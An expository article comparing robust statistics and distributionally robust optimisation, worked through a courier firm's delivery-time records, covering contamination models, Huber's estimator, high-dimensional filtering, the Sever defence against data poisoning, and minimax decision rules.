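# Robust optimisation for distribution shift, and how it differs from robust statistics

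## Two ways in which training data can mislead a learner

Robust statistics and robust optimisation are two approaches to making good decisions from imperfect data. Robust statistics studies estimators (rules for computing a quantity from data) that stay accurate when part of the data is wrong. Robust optimisation seeks the decision with the best worst-case result over a stated set of possibilities. When those possibilities are probability distributions, the field is called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO).

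Machine learning needs both robust statistics and robust optimisation, because a model trained on examples can fail for two reasons. The examples may contain errors, such as mistyped records, faulty sensor readings or deliberate tampering, or they may be accurate but come from a time or place unlike the one where people will use the model. The two problems can look the same in the data, and the remedy for one can make the other worse.

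### Learning by average loss

A learner is a procedure that takes examples and returns a model, which is a rule for making predictions. Each example pairs an input $x$ (a photograph, a list of symptoms, an address) with a label $y$, the right answer for that input. A loss function $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ gives the penalty for the prediction that a model with settings $\theta$ makes on input $x$ when the right answer is $y$. For yes-or-no questions, the penalty can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For numbers, a common choice is squared loss, the square of the difference between prediction and truth, so an error of 4 minutes gives a loss of 16 and an error of 16 minutes gives a loss of 256.

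The aim is a model with a low loss on average over all the cases that could arise. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, calls this expected loss the risk:

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(\theta; x, y)]$$

Here $P$ is the probability distribution that produces the cases. Nobody knows $P$, so nobody can compute the risk. What the learner does have is $n$ examples, and the principle of empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is to choose the $\theta$ with the lowest average loss on those:

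$$\hat R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Vapnik points out that least squares and maximum likelihood, both widely used in classical statistics, are instances of the principle.

A very small case is enough to show how ERM behaves. A courier firm wants to quote all its customers one delivery time. It has records of ten deliveries: eight took 10 minutes and two took 30. There is no input here, only a label, and the model is a single number $\theta$. Under squared loss the average is

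$$\frac{8(\theta-10)^2 + 2(\theta-30)^2}{10} = (\theta-14)^2 + 64,$$

which is lowest at $\theta = 14$, the ordinary mean. No delivery took 14 minutes. The quote is 4 minutes too long for eight customers and 16 minutes too short for the other two, and although the two 30s make up only a fifth of the records, they account for four fifths of the remaining loss of 64. Whether 14 is a good answer depends on what those two records are.

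### From clean data to the test distribution

The case for ERM rests on Vapnik's assumption that inputs and labels come from unknown but fixed distributions. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, show where this case can break down by following the data through four distributions. Problems can arise at each step from one distribution to the next. The clean distribution $P_\star$ describes the world at the time and place of collection, without recording errors. The training distribution $\bar P$ is what the collection process yields, including errors. The empirical distribution $\hat P_n$ is the finite sample, with weight $1/n$ on each example. The finished model has to perform on the test distribution $\tilde P$.

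Contamination makes the training distribution differ from the clean distribution. It can be accidental, as when a clerk types 30 instead of 10 or a stopwatch sticks. It can also be malicious, as in data poisoning, where an attacker plants examples chosen to damage the finished model. In the pure case that Blanchet and colleagues define, the test distribution equals the clean one, and only the training data are corrupted.

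Sampling error is the difference between the training distribution and the sample drawn from it. Suppose a fifth of all deliveries take 30 minutes and the rest take 10. A random batch of ten will contain no long deliveries about one time in nine, and ERM will then predict 10 minutes. About one time in eight, the batch will contain four or more, and ERM will predict 18 minutes or higher. Sampling error affects flexible models more, because they can fit the accidents of a particular sample, which is called overfitting. Vapnik showed that the possible gap between average loss on the sample and true risk depends on the number of examples relative to the model's capacity, which is roughly the variety of patterns it can fit. When that ratio is small, a model can fit the training data perfectly and still have a high true risk. In Vapnik's example, a neural network trained by ERM on 9,709 images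 of postal digits misread 5.1% of new ones. Methods that also limited capacity reduced this to 3.3%, compared with roughly 2.5% for human readers.

Distribution shift is a difference between the clean distribution and the test distribution. In the pure case, every training record is correct, but conditions have changed since the data were collected, or the model is being used in a different setting.

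Blanchet and colleagues classify these errors by whether they occur before or after the decision, meaning the learner's choice of model. Contamination occurs before it and distribution shift after it. They also place overfitting after the decision because, although the sample exists before the model does, the damage appears only when the model is applied to cases outside the sample.

More data of the same kind reduces sampling error, but if the training distribution is contaminated or the test distribution has shifted, a larger sample brings the learner closer to the best model for the wrong distribution. With ten thousand deliveries in the same proportions, ERM would still return 14, with less statistical uncertainty.

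Biased data collection is a borderline case between contamination and shift. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, give the example of social surveys, in which students at the researcher's own university are easy to reach and prisoners are not. Similarly, lenders have no repayment records for the applicants they rejected. No record in such data is false, so there are no errors to remove. The problem is that the people in the data differ from the people the model will serve, so Moreno-Torres and colleagues treat biased selection as a cause of shift.

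### Kinds of distribution shift

Researchers have been careless with names in this area. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found half a dozen terms for shift in general, and definitions of "covariate shift" that contradict one another. The definitions they proposed start from the two ways of factoring a joint distribution of inputs and labels:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x) = P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $P(x)$ differs between training and test, while the relation $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then has to work at night. The brightness and contrast of the images change, but a pedestrian should still be labelled a pedestrian. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive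 into Deep Learning, gives a first-hand account of a startup developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The startup had samples from patients and collected blood from university students as the healthy comparison. The two groups were easy to tell apart because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and alcohol consumption, but none of these differences would separate sick from healthy among real patients. The researchers the startup consulted doubted that any conventional method could repair the data.

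In label shift, by contrast, the frequency of the labels, $P(y)$, changes, while the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. Diagnosis is the standard example. Influenza causes the same fever in July as in January, but a fever in January is much more likely to be caused by influenza. A model that learned the summer frequencies will miss cases in winter. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use the term covariate shift for problems where the input causes the label, and label shift, which they call prior probability shift, for problems where the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms.

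In concept shift, the relation between input and label itself changes, so that the same $x$ calls for a different $y$. For example, Americans call the same fizzy drink "soda" in one region and "pop" in another, so a model that learned its vocabulary in one region will use the wrong word in the other. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme case in which, from tomorrow, every cat counts as a dog and every dog as a cat. The photographs look the same as before, so the learner cannot detect the change from them. No learner can cope with arbitrary shift, so any method for dealing with shift has to assume something about how far, or in what way, the test distribution may depart from the clean one.

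Subpopulation shift is the kind that matters most for the courier firm. The population consists of $K$ groups, each with its own distribution $P_k$. The groups stay the same and only their shares change. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, write this as

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k P_k, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi'_k P_k, \qquad \pi \neq \pi'.$$

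A model trained on the residents of a young town and then used in a town full of pensioners faces a shift in the mix of ages. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) warn in *Change is Hard* that an average can hide how badly a model does on a rare group. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, has 4,795 training photographs of birds. The largest group makes up 73% of them, and the smallest has only 56 images. A classifier could get all 56 wrong and still score 98.8% on the training set.

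Current models still have this problem. Kim and colleagues ran a simulation with TabPFN-3, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables of data. Two common groups made up 90% of the examples it was given and two rare groups made up the other 10%, but all four were equally common at test time. Accuracy averaged about 66% across the groups but was only about 31% in the worst one.

These categories overlap, and which one applies can depend on which variables are recorded. Suppose the courier firm records the district of each delivery, and orders from a distant district then increase. This is covariate shift, because the inputs have changed but the relation between district and delivery time has not. If the firm never recorded the district, the same events look like concept shift, because parcels with identical entries in the ledger now take longer. According to *LLM Embeddings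 Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024), missing variables are why changes in $P(y\mid x)$ are common in tabular data. In computer vision, where people label different images consistently, changes in the inputs are more common.

A harder situation arises when the test distribution contains inputs that never occurred in training, as when the firm opens in a new city. Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the usual measure of concept shift is then undefined. The measure compares the old relation between input and label with the new one, averaged over the inputs, but an input with no probability under the training distribution has no old relation. Chen and Xia instead compare labels at nearby inputs, which keeps the measure well defined, although the training data still contain no deliveries from the new city.

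### The two long deliveries

The two 30s are outliers, meaning that they lie far from most of the data. An outlier may be an error or a correct record of a rare case.

Suppose first that the two 30-minute entries are typing errors. The clerk typed 3 instead of 1 both times, and every delivery took 10 minutes. The right quote is then 10 minutes. A quote of 14 is wrong by 4 minutes every time, for a loss of 16 per delivery.

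Now suppose that they are correct. Both parcels went to a remote district, and the firm has just won a contract there. Let $p$ be the share of next year's deliveries that go to that district. The best quote is $10 + 20p$, and the expected loss from quoting 14 is $16 + 240p$. At $p = 0.2$, the share in the records, 14 is the best quote and its expected loss is 64, the same as on the training data. If half of next year's deliveries go to the district, the best quote is 20, with an expected loss of 100, while quoting 14 gives an expected loss of 136.

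The right answer is below 14 if there was a typing error and above 14 if the district is growing. The ten numbers are the same in both cases, so no calculation on them alone can distinguish the two. The firm might find out by checking an address book or asking the clerk, but suppose it can do neither and still has to quote a time.

### One word for both problems

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers use the word "robust" for protection against either danger. The usage goes back to the statistician George Box, whose job at the chemical company ICI after the war began with tests of rubber and plastics. His standard methods assumed that errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. He doubted this because the breaking strength of a material depends on its weakest link, and his plots of past data confirmed the doubt. In a 1953 paper he showed that violating the assumption hardly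 affects tests for comparing averages but badly affects tests for comparing variances. Box (1981) recalled in *This Week's Citation Classic* that this paper was the first to use "robust" to mean "insensitive to violation of assumptions". In 1964 Peter Huber began to build a mathematical theory of robustness for data in which a small fraction of the observations contain gross errors, and "robust statistics" has been associated with such data since.

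Box (1979), in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*, defined robustness broadly, as insensitivity to the departures from ideal assumptions that occur in practice. Contamination and distribution shift are both such departures, because empirical risk minimisation (ERM) assumes that training examples and future cases come from the same distribution. The term has become broader still in artificial intelligence, where Dietterich (2017), in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, asks that systems be robust to operator mistakes, badly specified goals, cyberattacks, errors in their models of the world, and aspects of the world that those models omit. For learning from data, Vepakomma's seminar notes, *Robustness in train and test time*, make a more useful division between train-time robustness, which covers corrupted training examples, and test-time robustness, which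 covers distribution shift.

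## Robust statistics: limiting the influence of outliers

Robust statistical methods are designed to produce an estimate close to the one the clean data would have given, even though nobody knows which records are wrong. Any guarantee that the estimate is close depends on how much of the data may be wrong and in what way.

### Models of contamination

Statisticians imagine an adversary who corrupts a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data in the most harmful way. Accidental errors are not chosen to do harm, but a guarantee against the worst corruption also covers them.

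In Huber's contamination model, the training distribution is

$$\bar P = (1-\varepsilon)P_\star + \varepsilon H.$$

Each record comes from the clean distribution $P_\star$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and from some other distribution $H$ with probability $\varepsilon$. An adversary chooses $H$ without seeing the sample and can only add false records, so every event keeps at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of its probability under $P_\star$.

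Total-variation contamination also lets the adversary remove true records. The adversary may choose any $\bar P$ within total-variation distance $\varepsilon$ of $P_\star$, where the distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If a fifth of the courier firm's deliveries take 30 minutes and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the adversary can replace all of those records with 10-minute ones, which Huber's model does not allow.

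An adaptive adversary is even more powerful, because it sees the $n$ clean examples before replacing up to $\varepsilon n$ of them with arbitrary ones. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) calls this strong contamination. It has become the standard model, according to *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025), and it includes total-variation contamination as a special case.

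### Influence and breakdown

The influence function measures how a very small amount of contamination at one value $x$ changes an estimate. Let $T(F)$ be the estimate for a distribution $F$, and let $\Delta_x$ be the distribution that always gives $x$. Then

$$\mathrm{IF}(x; T, F) = \lim_{t \to 0} \frac{T\big((1-t)F + t\Delta_x\big) - T(F)}{t}.$$

For the mean, this equals $x$ minus the mean of $F$, so an entry's influence has no upper limit. The courier firm's records have a mean of 14 minutes. Mixing in 1% of entries at 30 minutes raises the mean by 0.16 minutes, and mixing in 1% at 3,000 minutes raises it by almost 30 minutes.

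For the median $m$ of a distribution with density $f$, Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, derives

$$\mathrm{IF}(x) = \frac{\operatorname{sign}(x - m)}{2f(m)}.$$

The influence of a false entry $x$ on the median depends only on which side of the median $x$ falls. If the clean data follow a standard normal distribution, the size of this influence is 1.25 whether $x$ is 3 or 3 million. *Robust statistics* (Loh, 2023) shows that, within a broad class of estimators of the centre of a distribution, none has a smaller maximum influence than the median.

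The breakdown point concerns large amounts of contamination. Blanchet and colleagues define it as the smallest fraction of the sample that an adversary must corrupt to make the estimate arbitrarily bad. For the mean of $n$ records this is $1/n$, because adding $a$ to one record moves the mean by $a/n$, and the adversary can make $a$ arbitrarily large.

The median is much harder to break. With ten records, it lies halfway between the fifth and sixth smallest. If the adversary replaces four records with enormous numbers, the six true ones fill the first six places and the median stays among them. If he replaces five, a false number takes sixth place and he can move the median as far as he likes. The breakdown point is therefore 5/10, and in larger samples it remains at or just above one half. No estimator that shifts by the same amount as the data can do much better. Once half the records are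 false, they can be a shifted copy of the true half, and there is no way to tell from the numbers which half is true.

### Trimming, the median and Huber's loss

Deleting the outliers and averaging what is left can fail. Loh warns that several outliers can mask one another, so that a test for outliers rejects none of them. In the delivery records, the standard deviation is 8 minutes, so each 30 lies only 2 standard deviations above the mean, and a rule that deletes values more than 3 standard deviations from the mean would keep both. The rule would not catch larger errors either. If the clerk had typed 300 twice, the mean would be 68 and the standard deviation 116, so the two entries would still lie exactly 2 standard deviations above the mean.

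Trimming avoids the problem because it relies on rank instead of distance. The $\alpha$-trimmed mean drops the $\alpha n$ smallest and the $\alpha n$ largest values and averages the rest. With $\alpha = 0.2$, it drops two 10s and both 30s, and the remaining six 10s average 10. With $\alpha = 0.1$, one 30 remains and the estimate is 12.5. The breakdown point of the trimmed mean is about $\alpha$, so choosing $\alpha$ requires a rough idea of how many errors to expect.

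The median trims away everything except the middle of the data. For the delivery records it is also 10. When the data are clean, the median is less precise than the mean. For normally distributed data, it needs about 57% more observations to reach the same accuracy.

Huber's loss is a compromise between the two. It replaces the squared loss with a function $\rho$ of the error $t$, the difference between a record and the estimate:

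$$\rho(t) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 t^2 & \text{if } |t| \le k, \\ k|t| - \tfrac12 k^2 & \text{if } |t| > k. \end{cases}$$

The loss is squared for errors smaller than the threshold $k$, as it is for the mean. Beyond $k$ it grows linearly, as it does for the median, which limits how much one record can affect the estimate.

Take $k = 2$ minutes and look for the best quote $\theta$ between 10 and 12. The eight short deliveries are then within the threshold and the two long ones beyond it. The total loss is

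$$8\cdot\tfrac12(\theta-10)^2 + 2\,\big[2(30-\theta) - 2\big] = 4(\theta - 10)^2 + 116 - 4\theta.$$

Its derivative, $8(\theta - 10) - 4$, is zero at $\theta = 10.5$. Typing 300 instead of 30 would change the constant 116 but not the derivative, so the quote would still be 10.5 minutes. For other thresholds $k$ up to 16, the same calculation gives a quote of $10 + k/4$. The quote approaches the median as $k$ shrinks towards zero, and equals the mean of 14 when $k$ is 16 or more.

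### Huber's minimax theorem

Huber arrived at this loss in 1964 by asking which estimator does best against the worst contamination. Suppose each observation is an unknown centre $\theta$ plus noise. The noise has distribution $F = (1-\varepsilon)\Phi + \varepsilon H$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution, $\varepsilon$ is known, and $H$ is unknown but symmetric about zero. In large samples, the usual estimators scatter around $\theta$ with a variance of roughly $V(T,F)/n$. The number $V(T,F)$ is the asymptotic variance of the estimator $T$ under the noise $F$. Huber solved

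$$\min_T \; \max_F \; V(T, F),$$

where $F$ ranges over all the contaminated distributions just described. $T$ ranges over the translation-invariant estimators, meaning those whose result rises by 5 when every record rises by 5. The solution is the estimator that minimises Huber's loss, with the threshold given by

$$\frac{2\varphi(k)}{k} - 2\Phi(-k) = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon},$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. The more contamination there is, the lower the threshold. It is about 1.95 standard deviations for 1% contamination, 1.40 for 5% and 1.14 for 10%.

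The worst noise distribution is normal in the middle and has exponential tails beyond $k$. Huber had expected much heavier tails. His estimator is also the maximum likelihood estimator for that distribution, so neither the statistician nor the adversary can gain by changing strategy alone. The formulas in Loh's notes give these asymptotic variances:

| Estimator | Clean normal data | Worst case with 10% symmetric contamination |
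|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | unlimited |
| Median | 1.57 | 1.94 |
| Huber's loss, $k = 1.14$ | 1.08 | 1.49 |

Protecting against 10% contamination thus raises the variance by 8% when the data are clean. The theorem is a worst-case result, which robust optimisation also seeks. In robust statistics, however, the adversary chooses the errors in the training data, and the statistician still wants to estimate the centre of the clean distribution.

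Requiring $H$ to be symmetric is restrictive, since clerks may mistype in one direction only. One-sided errors cause a bias that no amount of data removes. For the median and normal data, the largest possible bias is $\Phi^{-1}\!\big(\tfrac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon)}\big)$, which is 0.14 standard deviations at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Loh shows that no translation-invariant estimator has a smaller worst-case bias. From one clean distribution, the adversary can produce two contaminated ones that are identical except that one is shifted 0.28 standard deviations to the right. The estimator's answers for the two must also differ by 0.28, but the true value is the same for both, so at least one answer is wrong by 0.14 or more. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar, in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, dropped the symmetry condition and found estimators that keep both variance and bias low.

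### Why many dimensions are harder

The delivery quote is a single number, but a trained model can have thousands of settings. The simplest problem with the same difficulty is estimating $d$ averages at once. In this problem, the clean data are normal with variance 1 in each of $d$ independent coordinates, and the error is the straight-line distance between the estimate and the true mean.

Taking the median of each coordinate separately can give a large error in high dimensions. Vepakomma's notes describe an attack in which the adversary places false points far out in all coordinates at once, which shifts every median. With 10% contamination, each median can shift by 0.14, so the total error across $d$ coordinates can reach $0.14\sqrt d$, which is 1.4 in 100 dimensions and 14 in 10,000. The error of the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, can also grow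 with $\sqrt d$.

The Tukey median avoids this weakness. It is a point with close to half the data on each side of every plane through it, and its error stays proportional to $\varepsilon$ in any number of dimensions. But computing it exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in all cases.

Deleting distant points does not work either. In 100 dimensions, a typical clean point lies about 10 from the mean, because its 100 small deviations add up. An adversary can also put a tenth of the data at distance 10, all in the same direction. These false points are no farther out than typical clean points, but together they move the mean by 1.

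### Filtering

For decades, statisticians had to choose between estimators that were accurate in high dimensions and estimators they could compute. In 2016 two groups, one of which included Diakonikolas and Kane, found methods that were fast and far more accurate than earlier fast ones. The main idea is that the methods don't need to find every outlier, because outliers scattered in random directions mostly cancel out. To move the mean, many outliers must lie in roughly the same direction, which Diakonikolas and Kane call a "conspiracy", and this increases the variance in that direction.

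If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the points moves the mean by $\delta$, those points must lie on average at least $\delta/\varepsilon$ away in the direction of the movement, so they add at least $\varepsilon(\delta/\varepsilon)^2 = \delta^2/\varepsilon$ to the variance in that direction. In the example with 100 dimensions, $\delta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so they add about 10 where the clean variance is 1. The direction of greatest variance is the top eigenvector of the sample's covariance matrix, which a computer can find quickly, and its eigenvalue is the variance in that direction.

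The argument only works if the clean points do not produce such effects themselves. The condition that rules this out is called stability. A set $S$ of clean points from a distribution with mean $\mu$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-stable if, for every direction $v$ (a vector of length 1) and every subset $S'$ containing at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the points,

$$\left|\frac{1}{|S'|}\sum_{x\in S'} v\cdot(x-\mu)\right| \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \left|\frac{1}{|S'|}\sum_{x\in S'} \big(v\cdot(x-\mu)\big)^2 - 1\right| \le \frac{\delta^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

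In words, deleting any fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean points leaves the average within $\delta$ of the true mean and the variance close to 1 in every direction. The first condition is also called resilience. Large samples from a normal distribution are stable with $\delta$ of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$. If we know only that the variance is bounded, $\delta$ is of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

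Stability assumes that no small part of the clean data has much influence. The delivery records satisfy this poorly if the two 30s are correct, because deleting those two records, a fifth of the data, moves the mean from 14 to 10. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If a few rare cases determine the mean, an adversary can delete them.

Given a stable clean sample that an adaptive adversary has corrupted, one version of the filter works as follows.

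1. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of the current points, and find the direction $v$ with the greatest variance.
2. If that variance is close to 1, stop and return the mean. A lemma guarantees that the mean is then accurate.
3. Otherwise, give each point a score equal to its squared distance from the current mean along $v$. Keep the scores of the highest-scoring fraction $\varepsilon$ of points and set the others to zero.
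4. Delete each point with a probability equal to its score divided by the highest score, and go back to step 1.

In the 100-dimensional example, suppose the adversary puts all his false points in one place. They lie about 9 from the corrupted mean along $v$, so each scores about 81, while clean points typically score in the low single digits. The first round deletes all the false points. The variance is then near 1, so the filter stops in the second round. A cleverer adversary would spread his points out, and the filter would delete some clean points too. The proof allows for this because, under stability, the outliers account for at least half of the total score whenever the variance is too large, so each round deletes at least as many outliers as clean points on average. Each deletion round also removes the point with the highest score, so the procedure must eventually stop.

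For normal data, the final error is of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ regardless of the number of dimensions $d$, although the number of examples required grows roughly as $d/\varepsilon^2$. An error of order $\varepsilon$ is unavoidable however much data there is, because two normal distributions whose means differ by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$ can look identical after contamination. Running time is no longer an obstacle. Li and colleagues note that the best current methods need only a logarithmic number of passes over the data.

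### Sever: filtering gradients

Methods for estimating means are also useful for training models, because training depends on an average. The gradient of the loss on one example is a vector that shows how the loss would change with each of the model's settings. Training usually stops where the average gradient is close to zero. Outliers distort the model by distorting this average, which they can do only if their gradients are large and point in similar directions. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) therefore applies the filter to gradients. It trains the model in the usual way, computes each example's gradient, and subtracts the average. It then finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, scores each example by its squared gradient along that direction, removes the highest-scoring examples, and trains again.

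On the delivery records, ERM with half the squared loss stops at 14. There the gradient $\theta - y$ is 4 for each short delivery and −16 for each long one, and the average is zero. The scores are 16 and 256, so the method removes the 30s first, and retraining gives 10. With a single setting, this is the same as removing the examples with the highest loss. With many settings the two methods differ, because coordinated outliers can distort the model so much that it fits them better than the good examples. The outliers then have low losses, and removing the examples with the highest loss deletes good ones.

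Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that, at the settings their method returns, the true average gradient is very likely to be at most of order $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$, plus any error from the training procedure itself, where $\sigma$ bounds the standard deviation of the clean gradients in any direction. This holds for any number of settings. The result also covers non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, but for these a small gradient does not guarantee a good model.

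They tested a simplified version of Sever, which removes a fixed share of examples in each round, on two real datasets with planted outliers. The first was a set of 4,137 training emails from the energy company Enron, each described by 5,116 features. They trained a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, to recognise spam after a poisoning algorithm had added false emails. Without outliers, the classifier misclassified 3% of new emails. With 1% outliers, Sever's error was 7.34% under the most damaging attack, compared with 13.43% to 20.48% for the other defences. Those defences removed examples with large losses, large gradients or unusual inputs.

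With 3% outliers, Sever's worst error rose to 13.53%. The error stayed at or below 7% in 42 of 48 attacks but was much higher in the other six. In those six, the model at first classified some of the outliers correctly, and these had zero gradients, so the filter could not detect them until earlier rounds had removed other outliers and the model had changed. Three rounds of removal instead of two reduced the error to 7.4% or less in all six.

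The second dataset recorded the activity of potential drugs, with 3,084 training examples and 410 features. With 10% outliers designed to evade the other defences, Sever had a mean squared error of 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the others. The error on the original data was 1.23. Most of the other defences did worse than removing nothing, because they mainly deleted good examples. When the researchers added only a few outliers, every method did better than ordinary training on the original data, apparently because that data already contained natural outliers.

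All the defences in these experiments had some help that a real user would not have. The researchers used the true share of outliers to decide how many data points to remove, and they tuned each model's regularisation (a penalty that keeps its settings small) on uncorrupted data. The advantage on the drug data was also modest. Still, the comparison between methods was fair, and the spam results show that the direction of a gradient can reveal outliers that its size does not.

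### Accuracy on the clean distribution

The guarantees of robust statistics, from Huber's theorem to Sever, all concern the clean distribution. Blanchet and colleagues interpret robust estimators as minimising loss jointly over the model and the possible clean distributions, but the target is still the clean distribution. The guarantees do not apply if the test distribution has shifted.

If the two long deliveries were typing errors, the trimmed mean and the median both give the right quote of 10 minutes. If the entries were correct and half of next year's parcels go to the remote district, a quote of 10 has an expected squared loss of 200, compared with 136 for the plain mean of 14. Even if the district's share stays at a fifth, the expected squared loss is 80 for a quote of 10 and 64 for a quote of 14.

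The same can happen to a rare group in a large dataset. The smallest group in the Waterbirds photographs makes up 1.2% of the training data, so a filter designed for 2% contamination could delete every picture in that group.

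## Robust optimisation: doing well on every distribution in a set

Suppose the courier firm trusts its records. Nearby deliveries take 10 minutes and remote ones take 30, but the firm does not know how next year's parcels will divide between the two districts. It needs a way to compare quotes without knowing the test distribution.

### Wald's minimax rule

The statistician Abraham Wald gave a general rule for such problems in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). He starts from a set of distributions, any of which may be the true one. Each decision procedure has a risk under each distribution, equal to the expected loss plus the cost of gathering the data. One procedure is clearly better than another if its risk is never higher and sometimes lower, but many pairs can't be ranked this way. A statistician who knows how probable each distribution is can choose the procedure with the lowest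 average risk, which Wald calls a Bayes solution. Often these probabilities are unknown or do not exist, and Wald thought it reasonable then to choose the procedure whose highest risk is lowest, the minimax solution. For payoffs instead of losses, the same rule is called maximin.

Many people make choices that fit this rule. In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, and another holds red and blue balls in unknown proportions. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) reports that many people prefer to bet on the urn with the known mix, and that such findings led to maxmin expected utility, a theory of choice based on the worst case. The preference may still be unwise. A firm with good evidence about next year's parcels would waste that evidence if it prepared for the worst conceivable year, unless it used the evidence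 to narrow the set.

### Uncertain numbers in a constraint

In engineering and operations research, robust optimisation began with uncertain numbers instead of uncertain distributions. *Robustness and Optimization* (Duchi, 2020) gives the example of a company that makes two drugs from two raw materials and must buy enough active ingredient for its planned output. Material A costs 100 per unit and has an ingredient content of 0.01, while material B costs 199.90 and has a content of 0.02. B is very slightly cheaper per unit of ingredient, so the most profitable plan on paper uses only B. But B's content can vary by 2% of its stated value, and A's by only 0.5%. The company spends about 87,700 on materials to make a profit of about 8,800, so if B turns out 2% weaker than stated, the lost sales cost more than a fifth of the profit. In Duchi's simulations, the plan frequently lost 15–20%.

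A robust plan has to work for every content within these ranges. The best one uses only material A, and its guaranteed profit is about 6% below what the original plan promised. In general, the problem is

$$\min_x f(x) \quad\text{subject to}\quad g(x,u) \le 0 \;\text{ for all } u \in U,$$

where $x$ is the plan, $f(x)$ its cost, $u$ the uncertain numbers and $U$ the set of values they may take. Soyster (1973), in *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*, introduced an early version for linear problems.

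The loss from protection can be much smaller than 6%. In *Robust Convex Optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998) designed a cantilever arm made of thin bars to carry a weight at its tip. They measured its compliance, which is lower for a stiffer structure. The best design for that weight alone had a compliance of 1, but a stray force a tenth as large, acting elsewhere, could raise it above 3,360. A design that also allowed for every stray force of that size had a compliance of 1.0024 under the main weight and at most 1.003 under the stray forces. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski suggest that many practical problems have a large number of nearly optimal solutions, and that ordinary optimisation tends to produce a fragile one.

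If $U$ contains a continuous range of values, the robust problem has infinitely many constraints and could be impossible to solve in practice. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski showed that when $U$ is an ellipsoid, a robust linear problem can be rewritten as a standard problem that computers solve efficiently. For some other combinations of problem and set, the robust version is NP-hard.

The set must also have sensible limits. If an adversary can push every number to its worst value at once, even the best plan may perform very poorly. Dietterich describes the common remedy of giving the adversary a budget for the total change. Solving the problem for several budgets shows how much each level of protection reduces performance.

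### From numbers to distributions

Robust optimisation over numbers ignores how often each value occurs, which is one reason Kuhn and colleagues give for why it can be too cautious. If the courier firm treats the length of a delivery as an unknown number, either 10 or 30 minutes, the minimax quote is 20 minutes, even if the firm is sure that only one parcel in a hundred will go to the remote district. Stochastic programming, an older approach, accounts for frequencies, but it minimises expected loss under a single distribution that it treats as known. ERM does the same with the sample's distribution.

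DRO combines the two approaches by taking expected losses and then looking for the worst distribution. Kuhn and colleagues trace it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should buy if he knows only the mean and variance of demand. For a learner, with $\mathcal Q$ as the uncertainty set, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal Q} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(\theta; x, y)].$$

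Let $\theta^*$ be the solution and $V^*$ the optimised value, which is the worst expected loss of $\theta^*$ over the set. If the test distribution $\tilde P$ lies in $\mathcal Q$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde P}\,[\ell(\theta^*; x, y)] \;\le\; \max_{Q \in \mathcal Q} \mathbb{E}_{Q}\,[\ell(\theta^*; x, y)] \;=\; V^*.$$

The bound holds because no member of a set can exceed the set's maximum. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that $V^*$ is also the smallest bound of this kind that any model can achieve.

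### The two districts

The simplest uncertainty set for the courier firm contains two distributions, one in which every parcel goes to the nearby district and one in which every parcel goes to the remote district. The squared losses are:

| Quote (minutes) | Loss in nearby district | Loss in remote district | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 14 | 16 | 256 | 256 |
| 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

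The robust answer is 20, because a lower quote has a loss above 100 in the remote district and a higher one has a loss above 100 in the nearby district. Eight of the ten records come from the nearby district, but this doesn't affect the answer.

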